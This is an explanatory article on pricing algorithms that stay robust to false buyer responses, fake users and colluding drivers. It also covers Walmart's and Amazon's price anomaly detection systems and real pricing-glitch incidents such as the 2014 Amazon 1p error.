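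This efficiency depends on trusting each refusal. To check a refusal, a shop has to post a price it believes is too high, and it loses a sale if that belief is correct. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Contextual Pricing*, proved that no algorithm can keep the log log T rate while adding only a loss proportional to $C$. In ordinary search, where small errors in either direction are harmless, false answers can add as little as a term proportional to $C$.

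### Going back to prices already ruled out

Kalupahana and colleagues return to binary search and add a way to undo mistakes. Before halving a price range again, their algorithm posts the prices at both ends. Buyers should accept the lower price and reject the higher one. If either response differs, the algorithm goes back to the previous, wider range.

In the kettle example, the false refusal leaves the range at £0 to £50. The algorithm posts £50 again as a check, and an honest customer buys. The algorithm then returns to the £0–£100 range, posts £50 once more and moves up to £50–£100. The false refusal adds two steps, each posting at most three prices. If the attacker also gives a false answer to the check, the search may go one level deeper into the wrong half, but each step there with honest answers brings it back up a level.

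For a million customers, the search stops after 20 halvings, when posting the lower end of the range costs at most £100 in total over all remaining sales. The algorithm must still check that the range is right. If $C$ is known, it keeps testing both ends until the range has passed $C+1$ times. A wrong range passes only when somebody lies, which happens at most $C$ times, so the algorithm can then post the lower end for all remaining sales.

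The value of $C$ has to be right, though. If the shop allows for 50 false answers and gets 100, a wrong range can pass 51 checks, and the shop then gets stuck in that range, just as it would with the naive search.

Without knowing $C$, the algorithm can never stop checking, but it can check less often. It posts the lower end most of the time and the upper end with probability

$$q = \min\left\{\frac{4\ln(T/\delta)}{s},\,1\right\},$$

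where $s$ is a counter that rises as the range survives and drops when a sale at the upper end exposes a contradiction, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The algorithm makes this random choice in every second round. For a million customers and δ = 1%, it checks every time until $s$ reaches about 74, then 7.4% of the time at 1,000 and 0.07% at 100,000. In the correct range, each of these checks loses a sale.

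### From 2020 to 2026

The first results covered products that differ from one another. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Airbnb apartments, where a guest's valuation depends on features such as location and cleanliness. The seller has to learn a weight for each of $d$ features. Each buyer's answer rules out some combinations of weights, and one false answer can rule out the true combination.

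The algorithm discards a combination only when more than a set number of answers contradict it. With an allowance of one, a valuation of £70 would remain possible after a single refusal at £50. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$, because it runs several copies of itself in parallel and uses some so rarely that they receive few false answers. Its regret is of order $C d^3$ times a power of log(T/δ).

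Gupta and colleagues cut this to $C d \log\log T$ by treating an existing algorithm for honest buyers as a black box. False answers still multiplied the $\log\log T$ term, so each one cost more the longer the sales period lasted. They removed the multiplication only for a single product with false answers in one direction. *Robust Contextual Pricing* describes these answers as refusals that appear as sales, while Kalupahana and colleagues say they are false refusals. False refusals would matter more to a shop, since refusing is free and a false purchase usually costs the buyer money.

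Kalupahana and colleagues separated the effects of corruption ($C$) and the time horizon ($T$) on regret for a single product with false answers in both directions. Their method's regret is of order $C + \log T$ if the seller knows $C$ and $C + \log^2 T$ if not. Two of them, Castiglioni and Stradi, extended this to products with features in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026).

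After a sale or refusal, the extension multiplies the credibility of some combinations of weights by 1.5 and of others by 0.5, so it never discards a combination. One false answer can halve the credibility of the true combination, but two honest answers that favour it then raise its credibility to 1.125 times the original value (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

When $C$ is known, the algorithm also divides its past prices into separate groups, each giving a cautious estimate of the next product's valuation. In a simplified version with $2C+1$ groups, false answers can spoil at most $C$ of them, so the algorithm posts the $(C+1)$th highest estimate. With $C = 1$ and estimates of £69.98, £69.99 and a spoiled £90, it posts £69.99. If the spoiled estimate were £20, it would post £69.98. The actual algorithm needs more groups because a sale doesn't show whether the price was close to the valuation.

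The table compares the bounds as Castiglioni and Stradi list them. The numbers are for a million customers, 100 false answers and a 1% chance of failure, first with one feature and then with ten. They use base-2 logarithms and leave out constant factors, so they show how the bounds grow but don't estimate a shop's losses.

| Work | Bound if C is known | 1 / 10 features | Bound if C is unknown | 1 / 10 features |
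|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | $C d^3 \log^2 T$ | 40,000 / 40 million | $(C + \log T)\,d^3 \log^2 T \log(1/\delta)$ | 317,000 / 317 million |
| Gupta and colleagues | $C d \log\log T$ | 430 / 4,300 | $(C/\delta + \log(T/\delta))\,d \log\log T$ | 43,000 / 433,000 |
| Kalupahana and colleagues | $C + \log T$ | 120 / – | $C + \log T + \log T \log(T/\delta)$ | 650 / – |
| Castiglioni and Stradi | $Cd + d^2 \log T$ | 120 / 3,000 | $Cd + d^2 \log T + d \log T \log(T/\delta)$ | 650 / 8,300 |

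The newest bound isn't always the lowest. With ten features and a known $C$, the 2025 bound is smaller until there are about 60 false answers. It is high for an unknown $C$ mostly because it is calculated for 99% certainty, and the formula divides $C$ by the 1% chance of failure.

Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that the $\log^2 T$ is necessary when the seller doesn't know $C$ and wants a cost proportional to $C$ that fails with probability at most 1/T. If the valuation is £50, every test of a higher price loses a sale, so a seller with low regret runs few such tests. If the valuation is really £100, an attacker can answer for a while as though it were £50, then lie in randomly chosen later rounds. When tests are rare enough, the chance that his lies fall on every test in a long stretch is more than 1/T, and if they do, the seller goes on charging £50 or less. Castiglioni and Stradi used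 generative AI to help develop this construction and state that they verified the argument themselves. The result matters more to theory than to practice, because few shops need a guarantee that fails only once in a million runs.

### The bounds with their constants

The proofs by Kalupahana and colleagues include the constants. With $C$ known, regret is at most

$$5\log_2 T + 19C + 3,$$

which comes to about 2,000 units for a million customers and 100 false answers. That is £200,000, or 0.3% of the £70 million the shop could have earned. With $C$ unknown, the limit is

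$$66 + 20\ln T\,\ln(T/\delta) + 134\log_2 T + 381C,$$

or about 45,900 units at δ = 1%. This is £4.6 million, or 6.6% of revenue. The naive search could lose £20 million to one false answer.

The second guarantee becomes useless once there are more than about 1,800 false answers among a million customers, because the limit then exceeds the shop's entire possible revenue. With 10,000 customers, seven false answers are enough. Knowing $C$ helps a lot, since the first formula still guarantees some revenue with up to about 37,000 false answers among a million customers.

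These are worst-case limits, and the constants are probably much too high for typical cases. In the traced example, one lie added a few rounds. A simulation could measure how much the algorithm loses in practice, but the paper contains only proofs.

### Buyers who refuse now to pay less later

The bounds on $C$ hold regardless of why people lie. They are less helpful when a repeat customer profits from lying, because she may lie thousands of times.

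*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem on advertising exchanges, where one advertiser may want thousands of a publisher's ad slots a day. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the publisher's minimum price is effectively a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the advertiser refuses every price above £1, an ordinary learning algorithm earns nothing at higher prices and settles near £1. Its regret is low by the usual definition, because £1 was the best fixed price given the advertiser's responses. The paper therefore defines strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

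Their defence relies on the buyer being impatient. For example, an ad slot is worth little to a film distributor after the premiere. If each purchase is worth γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before, all of them together are worth only about ten immediate purchases. Amin and colleagues call this total the buyer's horizon, $T_\gamma$.

For a buyer with a fixed valuation, their algorithm starts at the maximum price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Over a million rounds, the recommended cut is about 0.1%. Suppose the buyer's valuation is £70 and the price has fallen to £69.50. By refusing, she gives up 50p of benefit now and saves 7p on every later purchase, which is worth about 62p to her today, so she refuses. At about £69.38, the two are equal, and from then on she always buys. The publisher loses some 366 sales on the way down and 62p on each later one, about £650,000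 in total, or 0.9% of revenue. The proven limit,

$$\sqrt{T}\left(4vT_\gamma + 2v\ln\frac{1}{v}\right) + v,$$

where $v$ is the valuation, allows for £2.85 million.

More patient buyers hold out longer. At γ = 0.99, the same buyer waits until the price falls to about £63.70. Amin and colleagues prove that if she doesn't discount the future at all, every algorithm can lose a fixed share of revenue, however long the sales last.

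This algorithm protects the publisher against a self-interested buyer but not a malicious one. Each refusal permanently lowers its price, so 100 refusals by a buyer who only wants to hurt the publisher would cut the price by almost 10% and cost the publisher about £6.6 million over the next million sales. Kalupahana and colleagues' method can limit the loss from 100 false answers to £200,000 if the number of false answers is known. Conversely, their guarantee doesn't help against a patient buyer who lies in a tenth of all rounds.

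Huh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, consider several strategic buyers at once. Their example is a bakery that offers too little for its daily milk until the producer lowers the price. Buyers submit sealed bids, and the seller secretly learns from only some of them, so any one low bid is unlikely to affect future prices. The seller also occasionally charges a random price, so a bakery that bids far below its true valuation will sometimes miss milk it would gladly have bought. The paper's guarantee holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no buyer could gain by changing only their own strategy.

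This generality is expensive. Huh and Kandasamy's regret is of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar\gamma}{1-\bar\gamma}}\right)\sqrt{T\log(T/\epsilon)} + \epsilon T,$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is an upper limit on the buyers' patience and ε is both the share of random prices and roughly the share of revenue the seller is prepared to lose. With ε = 0.1, $\bar\gamma$ = 0.9 and all constants left out, a million rounds give a limit of about 4 million units, more than the seller could possibly earn. It takes about two billion rounds to bring the limit down to 20% of the maximum. The computing time also rises so steeply as ε shrinks that nobody could run the algorithm at this accuracy. Huh and Kandasamy show that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no seller algorithm of this kind can avoid the problem, even with honest buyers.

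### Rankings with fake users

False signals can also exclude a product permanently. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shop that learns the best order for its products from clicks. Customers look at the products from the top down and stop when they click on one or lose patience. Of the $T$ visitors, $F$ are fake, and the shop can't tell which.

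A standard method, called upper confidence bound, ranks products by the highest click rate that is still plausible given the data. It copes well with fake clicks on a poor product, because the product moves to the top, real customers ignore it and its estimated click rate falls. But if fake users make a good product look unpopular, it drops down the list, customers no longer see it, and no new data arrives to correct the mistake. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that on the order of $\log^2 T$ fake users among $T$ visitors can keep the wrong product on top indefinitely. In their construction, this is about 760 out of a million visitors, assuming natural logarithms.

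Their first defence requires knowing $F$. It ranks one product permanently above another only when fake users couldn't have produced the difference. If 100 of the 1,000 people who saw the kettle might be fake, they could have changed its click rate by 10 percentage points, so a 5-point lead could be entirely their doing. After 10,000 views, the same 100 could have changed it by only one point. Until the evidence is clear, the algorithm gives priority to products that fewer people have seen, which prevents a good one from disappearing. Lost clicks are of order $\log T + F$.

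The second defence doesn't need to know $F$. It runs about 20 learners for a million visitors and uses the first for half of them, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on. With 100 fakes, the seventh learner receives fewer than one of them on average. It learns slowly but reliably, so its conclusions are passed down to the faster learners, and the algorithm drops any learner whose rankings become contradictory. The slower learners also receive the faster ones' data, at a much reduced weight. Lost clicks are of order $F \log T$, so the loss per fake still grows with time, as it did in pricing before 2026.

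The hidden factors matter here too. For two products whose click rates differ by 10 percentage points, the first defence loses at most about 19,000 clicks in a million visits with 100 fakes. The limit adds a term for every pair of products, so with 50 products it exceeds a million. In simulations on synthetic data, the second defence did better than the first even though it didn't know $F$, which suggests that the proven limits are a poor guide to choosing an algorithm.

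### What a shop could use

The least realistic assumption in the 2026 papers is that every customer has the same valuation, or at least that the product's features determine it exactly. In the first section's example, 34 of 100 visitors bought at £25 and the other 66 honestly refused. A model that assumes a single valuation has to treat many honest answers as false, so $C$ becomes a large fraction of $T$. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the best possible regret without any manipulation is of order $\log \log T$ for identical customers, $\sqrt{T}$ for customers who vary at random and $T^{2/3}$ if valuations change arbitrarily. For a million customers, these are roughly 4, 1,000 and 10,000.

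Another problem is that, when $C$ is unknown, Castiglioni and Stradi assume the attacker decides which rounds to corrupt before the seller draws a price. Real buyers see the price first, and a clever one would lie only when the seller makes one of its rare high-price checks. The theorem can still apply if $C$ counts every round in which the buyer was ready to lie, but that count may be far larger than the number of actual lies. Castiglioni and Stradi's algorithm is also slow. Its running time grows as $T^d$, so a million rounds with two features would take on the order of a trillion steps.

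Nobody seems to have tested any of these algorithms on live sales. A shop could first simulate customers with varying valuations, add false refusals and compare the algorithms' losses with those of its current model.

Even without the theorems, a shop can use some of these ideas. It can retest a price it has ruled out, preferably on different customers, and do so less often as evidence accumulates. It can also set a customer's price without using her own history. Amin and colleagues note that a buyer who appears only once has no reason to lie, since the lie can only affect other people's prices. The same is true of a repeat customer whose answers never affect her own price. This doesn't stop a coordinated group, whose members can refuse offers to lower one another's prices, or a competitor willing to lower everyone's price.

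## Walmart's checks on its own prices

A pricing algorithm can set a bad price even when every buyer is honest, if somebody enters the wrong data. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan and Li, 2019) describes how Walmart Labs looked for such mistakes. Walmart's algorithm calculated prices for tens of millions of products from distributors' costs, Walmart's store prices, competitors' prices and the prices of independent sellers on its site. More than a million prices and 100,000 costs changed every day. If a wrong cost led Walmart to sell download codes for a computer game too cheaply, it could lose a lot of money within minutes and be unable to get the codes back.

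### Four price histories

The simplest check flags any price more than three standard deviations from the product's past average. The table applies it to four products.

| Product | Last eight weekly prices | Accepted range | Today's price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | £25, 25, 24, 25, 25, 26, 25, 25 | £23.50–£26.50 | £17.50, a genuine sale | False alarm |
| Stove | £30, 20, 30, 20, 30, 20, 30, 20 | £10–£40 | £12, typed instead of £21 | Missed |
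| Lamp | £20 every week | £20 only | £20.50, a genuine increase | False alarm |
| Rope | None (new product) | None | £2.50, typed instead of £25 | Missed |

The kettle's price has a standard deviation of only 50p, so an ordinary 30% discount is 15 standard deviations below average. The stove is on sale every other week, which raises its price's standard deviation to £5 and makes the accepted range too wide to catch the typing error. The lamp's price has a standard deviation of zero, so the check flags a change of even a penny. The rope has no past prices to compare against.

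Exempting products on sale from price checks would leave a shop unprotected for much of the year. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports that sales events cover about 35% of the year at Zalando, a European fashion retailer whose regular discounts range from 0% to 70%. Prices also change more often during these events, so there are more chances for mistakes.

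### Comparing a price with its cost

Walmart's simplest model compares a product with others in its department instead of with its own past. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the price and the cost, and does the same for four other figures, including the average historical price. The anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \sum_i \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is one of the five log ratios, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and standard deviation in that department. The model is called Gaussian naive Bayes, because it assumes that each ratio follows a normal distribution and is independent of the others.

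Suppose the log ratio of price to cost averages 0.5 in the camping department, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical price is about 1.65 times the cost. If the kettle costs the shop £15, its sale price of £17.50 has a log ratio of 0.15 and adds 3.0 to the score. The stove costs £16, so the mistaken £12 price adds 15.5. The lamp costs £12 and its price adds 0.03. The rope costs £15 and its price adds 131. Using this ratio alone and a threshold of 9, which corresponds to three standard deviations, the model flags only the two mistaken prices.

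The other ratios help when the cost is wrong. If somebody enters the kettle's cost as £1.50 and the algorithm lowers the price to £2.48, the ratio of price to cost still looks normal. But the ratio of the average historical price to the cost is ten times too high, and so are the ratios for any other reference prices. When several ratios are abnormal at once, the system flags the cost to reviewers as suspect, along with any figure still close to it, such as the new £2.48 price.

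Walmart Labs trained a separate model for each of 160 departments. A department with fewer than nine examples used the model for the larger group it belonged to. Walmart Labs also kept the standard deviation of each ratio at 0.01 or above, which prevents the lamp's problem in departments where prices hardly vary.

### Five models, tested on known mistakes

Ramakrishnan and Li compared this model with four others. An isolation forest splits the data at random and measures how quickly each item is separated from the rest, which tends to happen sooner for unusual items. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an item's features and then tries to reconstruct them, and it reconstructs unusual items poorly. The other two, a random forest and gradient boosting, combine many decision trees and learn from labelled mistakes. The tree-based models used 121 features, including competitors'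 prices, stock levels, customer ratings, the type of promotion and the change in price since the day before.

| Model | Needs labelled mistakes | Features | Precision | Recall | Time to check one price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | No | 5 | 28.9% | 23.0% | 0.09 ms |
| Isolation forest | No | 121 | 75.6% | 57.9% | 29.9 ms |
| Autoencoder | No | 89 | 65.7% | 54.8% | 0.93 ms |
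| Gradient boosting | Yes | 121 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 0.17 ms |
| Random forest | Yes | 121 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 215.9 ms |

The test set had 1,068 mistakes among 1,068,000 items, or 0.1%. Ramakrishnan and Li chose that share because it seemed reasonable. The random forest found about 1,007 of the mistakes and wrongly flagged about 64 other items. If mistakes were ten times rarer, the same error rates would give a precision of about 61% instead of 94%.

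The test was also easier than real use. To build its set of normal examples, Walmart Labs assumed that most catalogue prices were correct and removed items with extreme values in the main price features. This removed some real mistakes, but probably also many unusual correct prices, which a detector is most likely to flag wrongly. Employees had noticed about two thirds of the labelled mistakes, and reviewers had confirmed the rest after the system flagged them. The 94% recall therefore covers only the kinds of mistake that employees or the system had already found.

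### Blocking a price in under a millisecond

Walmart ran a daily job that tested the whole catalogue with the random forest and the Gaussian model together and sent the most important alerts to a review team. A second system tested new prices before they went live. If a price was abnormal and the possible loss was large, the system kept the old price and alerted a specialist in that product category, who could fix the data or set a price by hand.

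Walmart Labs used the Gaussian model in the live system partly because decisions there had to take well under a millisecond. Speed doesn't fully explain the choice, since gradient boosting took only 0.17 milliseconds and missed 4% of the mistakes in the test, while the Gaussian model missed 77%. The Gaussian model could also run before Walmart had many labelled mistakes, and looking up five ratios is presumably easier than collecting 121 features for every update.

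### The alerts people reviewed

Reviewers could handle only a fixed number of alerts a day, so the system ranked them partly by how much each pricing error was estimated to cost Walmart. For a price that is too low, the estimate is the gap between the price and the highest reference figure, multiplied by the stock. If the kettle's price is £2.50, a competitor charges £26 and there are 400 in stock, the estimate is 23.50 × 400 = £9,400. For a price that is too high, the estimate is the lowest reference figure multiplied by the stock, on the assumption that nobody buys. If that figure is the kettle's cost of £15, the estimate is 15 × 400 = £6,000, whether the mistaken price is £60 or £250.

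The reference figures can be wrong too. If the system records the competitor's £26 as £2,600, the estimated loss on a correctly priced kettle is over £1 million, and the kettle goes near the top of the queue. Walmart wants to correct that record, but the correction is worth less than the estimated loss.

Over two months the daily job produced 5,205 alerts, of which 1,625 had a resolution when Ramakrishnan and Li analysed them. A review typically took one to two weeks. Reviewers judged only 53.5% of the resolved alerts to be real mistakes, well below the 80% Walmart Labs was aiming for. (The paper gives the number of false positives as both 836 and 756, but only 756 fits this percentage.)

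The researchers checked 100 of the alerts marked as false positives and found that about 49 were correct. Category specialists had considered an item fine if its price and cost were correct, even when a wrong competitor price could have distorted its price later. Applying that share to all 756 such alerts raises the precision to 76.2%. Because the sample was only 100 alerts, the share has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true precision could be between about 72% and 81%. The researchers could not measure recall.

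### Attacks that look like normal prices

Walmart Labs built the system to find data errors, such as mistyped costs. An opponent might study the alarm thresholds and try to stay below them. The system would still catch a crude attack, such as a rival advertising a kettle for £2.50 so that Walmart's algorithm matches the price. If a group of buyers refused offers until the price fell to £3, that would look strange too.

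The checks would not catch slow manipulation that keeps the price within the normal range. In the camping example, the threshold of 9 accepts any kettle price from £13.57 to £45.06, and the bottom of that range is below cost. If a group of sellers lowered the price by 1% a week, it would fall from £25 to £20.45 in 20 weeks, which would add only 0.9 to the score. The average historical price would fall too, and the model, which is retrained weekly, would adapt to the lower prices if the attack affected most of the department. The checks would probably also miss the false refusal in the previous section that kept a £70 kettle at £49.99. Fake clicks that promote a kettle don't change its price, so no price check can detect them.

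Comparing a product with its peers can reveal a slow change. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) uses this approach to find Dominick's supermarkets whose regular prices diverged from those of other stores in the same pricing zone. It ignores promotions, compares each item's price with its usual level in that store, and subtracts the median change across the zone that week. A store counts as different if at least 60% of its items stay at least 3% away from the zone in the same direction for at least 12 weeks, with a median difference of at least 5%.

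An online shop could compare its kettle with similar kettles this way, but 12 weeks is a long time to lose money. The subtraction also removes any change that affects the whole group. A poorly chosen comparison can hide even more. A first version compared each store's price with the most common price in its zone. It found only one case, because prices had risen in a third of a zone's stores and fallen in another third, so the most common price was often one that had changed.

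### The evening everything cost a penny

A hard limit is simpler than an alarm, and it works immediately without a reviewer. If the kettle has a price floor of £16, the shop never lists it for less, even if a model rates a lower price as plausible.

Sellers on Amazon's UK site needed such a floor on 12 December 2014. Many used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically changed their prices to keep up with competitors. A fault in the tool cut some prices to 1p between 7pm and 8pm. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers paid £146.59. Digital Trends' *Christmas comes early for UK Amazon shoppers* quotes another seller who received 1,600 orders within the hour. Amazon cancelled the vast majority of orders, but not those that had already shipped.

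Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributed the glitch to a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering prices. This is plausible because the tool reacts to competitors, some of whom use the same tool. However, Channel 4 News reported the same day that the cause was still unclear.

RepricerExpress let sellers set a minimum price, as The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* explains. Either the affected sellers hadn't set one, or the fault got past it. A minimum enforced by the pricing software may fail along with that software, so it is safer to enforce it in a separate system. Amazon began doing this on 14 January 2015, according to RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*, enforcing each seller's own minimum and maximum and applying default limits based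 on past prices where a seller had set none. It deactivated listings outside the limits until the seller confirmed or corrected the price.

A price floor also needs its own data, because an error in the recorded cost can lower the floor. If a shop sets the floor at 5% above cost, the kettle, which costs the shop £15, has a floor of £15.75. If somebody enters the cost as £1.50, the floor drops to £1.58 and the mistaken price of £2.48 passes.

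Even correct price limits on individual products can miss a mistake in the total. Tom's Hardware's *Shopper scores $1,000 in PC hardware for just $86* describes a customer who put a processor, a motherboard and a $557 memory kit in his basket at Newegg, an electronics retailer. Each had a normal price, but a faulty bundle discount cut the total to $86.98. Newegg honoured the order. A limit on the total discount at checkout would have stopped the order.

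Such a limit can be generous and still be useful. A maximum discount of 75% would allow everything in Zalando's usual range, but it would have blocked the 80% discounts on Jack Daniel's at the Australian retailer Coles in August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026) reports that those discounts drew so many shoppers that Coles's website and app crashed.

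Shops can't count on reversing a pricing mistake after the sale. In *A retailer sold iPad Airs for $17, now it wants them back*, Thubron describes how the Italian retailer MediaWorld sold €879 tablets for €15 and waited 11 days before asking buyers to return them or pay most of the difference. A consumer lawyer doubted that MediaWorld had a solid legal basis for the request, since buyers might have taken the price for an aggressive promotion.

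Floors and ceilings do little against gradual manipulation, because an attacker can still move the price anywhere between them, but they do cap the loss. With a floor of £16, an attacker can't cost the shop more than £9 on each £25 kettle, apart from lost sales. Tight limits also block legitimate price changes, and the shop has to update them when costs rise or a season ends. *Guardrailed Elasticity Pricing* (2025) describes a compromise for subscription businesses: a price that breaks a limit triggers a fallback price and needs a manager's approval.

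### Ceilings for other people's prices

Walmart couldn't reuse its 2019 system for the independent sellers on its marketplace because data on their costs and stock levels was missing or unreliable. *A Marketplace Price Anomaly Detection System at Scale* (Sarpal, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system it built instead, which handles about 100 million updates a day. The system collects reference prices from sources such as competitors' websites and Walmart's own stores, multiplies one price estimate by a fixed tolerance to get a ceiling, and removes any offer above it.

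Reference prices can be wrong. Suppose the references for a kettle are £24, £26 and a mistaken £90, and the tolerance is 1.5. Multiplying the average of all three by the tolerance gives a ceiling of £70. The new system first tries to discard abnormal references and then takes a weighted average of the rest, which would lower the ceiling to about £37.50. Past prices aren't always reliable, because for some products most of the recorded reference prices were far too high. Calculating ceilings in advance didn't work well either, since they soon went out of date and didn't cover new products.

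Ceilings that are too low remove honest offers. On Amazon's forum, Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr complained in *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error* that Amazon had deactivated a £149 product because it expected a price of £50, which was less than the seller had paid. Another seller replied that Amazon itself had last sold it at that price in April. This is one seller's account, but it suggests that anyone who can lower the reference price, perhaps by selling a few units at a loss, might get competitors' offers removed. Walmart's sellers can dispute a removal, and a successful dispute raises the ceiling for everyone who sells that product.

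### Asking a language model whether a price is fair

At Amazon, Sartipi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to copy how human auditors judge prices. In *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, a language model chooses comparable products, decides whether each is better or worse than the target, and judges whether the target costs too much. A better product at a much lower price is evidence that the target is overpriced. In their preferred version, a single worse product at a much higher price is enough for the model to accept the target's price. They counted a price as much higher or lower if it differed by at least 50%.

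On 40 products, half of which auditors had called overpriced, this version had a precision of 100% and a recall of 38%. But almost all the recall figures in the paper are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they rest on eight overpriced products instead of 20. If so, the 100% precision comes from three correct flags. A larger test used 185 correctly priced products that Amazon's existing systems had wrongly flagged, and the new method agreed with the auditors on 76.3% of them. Reducing the required difference to 30% doubled the recall but lowered this agreement to 52.6%.

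The method is too slow and expensive to check every price before it goes live. It processed about 37 products an hour at roughly 10 cents each, which would come to $42 million for 400 million products. Sartipi and colleagues intend it mainly to help auditors, who can read its explanations and overrule it.

They didn't test the method against sellers who try to mislead it. An obvious way to do so would be to exploit the rule that accepts a product's price if just one worse product costs more. A seller could list a poor kettle at £130 to make one at £80 look reasonable. The method makes this harder by using median prices from several sellers, so a single false listing shouldn't be enough, but a group of sellers could still agree on a false price.

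## Drivers who withhold supply to raise ride-hailing prices

Ride-hailing drivers can raise a fare without entering any false data. Uber and Lyft add a surge charge when riders outnumber the available drivers. Drivers who switch off their apps really are unavailable, so the fare goes up, and they can switch the apps back on to collect the higher fare.

### The parking lot at Reagan National

In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported, in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, that drivers were going offline together to raise fares at Reagan National Airport in Arlington, Virginia. Between 120 and 150 drivers waited in the airport lot for the evening rush, and several times a night they all went offline for a minute or two. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) quotes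 a driver who said they knew when every plane landed and went offline five minutes before. The surge then reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

The drivers complained that Uber kept 35% to 40% of what riders paid. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, didn't deny the practice and described it as working together within the companies' terms. Lyft said manipulating fares violated its guidelines and could get a driver removed. Uber said the behaviour was neither widespread nor permitted and that it had technical safeguards. Uber also capped the surge fee at the airport.

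There is some evidence against the claim that the practice is not widespread. Salon (2019) describes a second WJLA report, a few weeks later, in which drivers from across the country told similar stories. *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) also cites growing evidence that workers on such platforms understand surge pricing and collude to create shortages. But interviews can't show how often this happens or how much it costs riders.

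### When it pays to go offline

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, model the decision as a game between two drivers. They wait for an average of $D$ customers, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. If $S$ drivers are online and $S < D$, the fare is

$$p(S,D) = p_{base} + p_{max}\,\frac{D-S}{D},$$

where $p_{base}$ is the ordinary fare and $p_{max}$ the highest possible surge fee. A driver who goes offline returns fast enough to accept a customer before the fare drops again.

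If both drivers stay online, each gets a customer with probability $D/2$ at the ordinary fare. If only one goes offline, the other is certain to get a customer, and the offline driver gets one of the remaining customers with probability $D-1$. If both go offline, they share the customers equally at the highest fare. The table shows a driver's average earnings with an ordinary fare of $20 and a maximum surge fee of $15.

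| Average customers | Both online | Online, other driver offline | Offline, other driver online | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $22.50 | $4.50 | $21.00 |
| 1.5 | $15.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $26.25 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $26.67 | $21.33 | $31.50 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers would earn more if both went offline than if both stayed online, but each earns more by staying online whatever the other does. With 1.5, each driver does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With 1.8, each earns more by going offline whatever the other does. Drivers therefore earn more by withholding supply when there are nearly as many customers as drivers, because even the last driver to return will probably find a customer.

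The airport drivers sometimes waited for hours, so there were usually too many of them for this condition to hold. It may have held briefly when a plane landed, which would explain why they timed their log-offs to the arrivals. A game that two drivers play once leaves out the fact that these drivers sat in the same lot every evening, where it was presumably easy to see who had cheated.

Larger groups of drivers don't necessarily gain from withholding supply. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) proves that going offline until the price rises can be a Nash equilibrium among many drivers and still reduce their total earnings, if the market is dense enough.

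Uber's limit on the surge fee can discourage drivers from going offline together, but Schröder and colleagues warn that it can backfire when riders are sensitive to price. In the two-driver game with 1.5 customers, going offline together stops being an equilibrium once the maximum fee is below $12. Now suppose there are two customers on average, and each extra dollar puts off 1.5% of them. With a maximum fee of $30, a driver should stay online whatever the other driver does. She earns $35 online instead of $27.50 offline if he is offline, and $20 instead of $19.25 if he is online. With a maximum of $10, she should go offline in both cases, earning $25.50 instead of $25 if he is offline and $21.25 instead of $20 if he is online. Going offline is worthwhile only with the lower maximum because the higher surge drives away too many of the riders she needs when she returns.

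### What 28 million fares can show

Schröder and colleagues also looked for artificial surges in real prices. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million Uber fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas, with a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds. They calculated the ordinary fare from Uber's rates and the expected length of the trip, and treated the rest of each estimate as the surge fee.

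On the route from Reagan National to Washington's Union Station, the fee jumped up and down repeatedly in the late evening, with no apparent correlation with the number of seats on arriving planes. The jumps were all equally high because of Uber's new limit, which evidently hadn't stopped them.

To find places similar to Reagan National, the researchers separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from fast ones, which come from the surge fee. Fast changes were large and frequent in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, as at Reagan National. San Francisco had large but infrequent surges, and Brussels had no significant surge activity.

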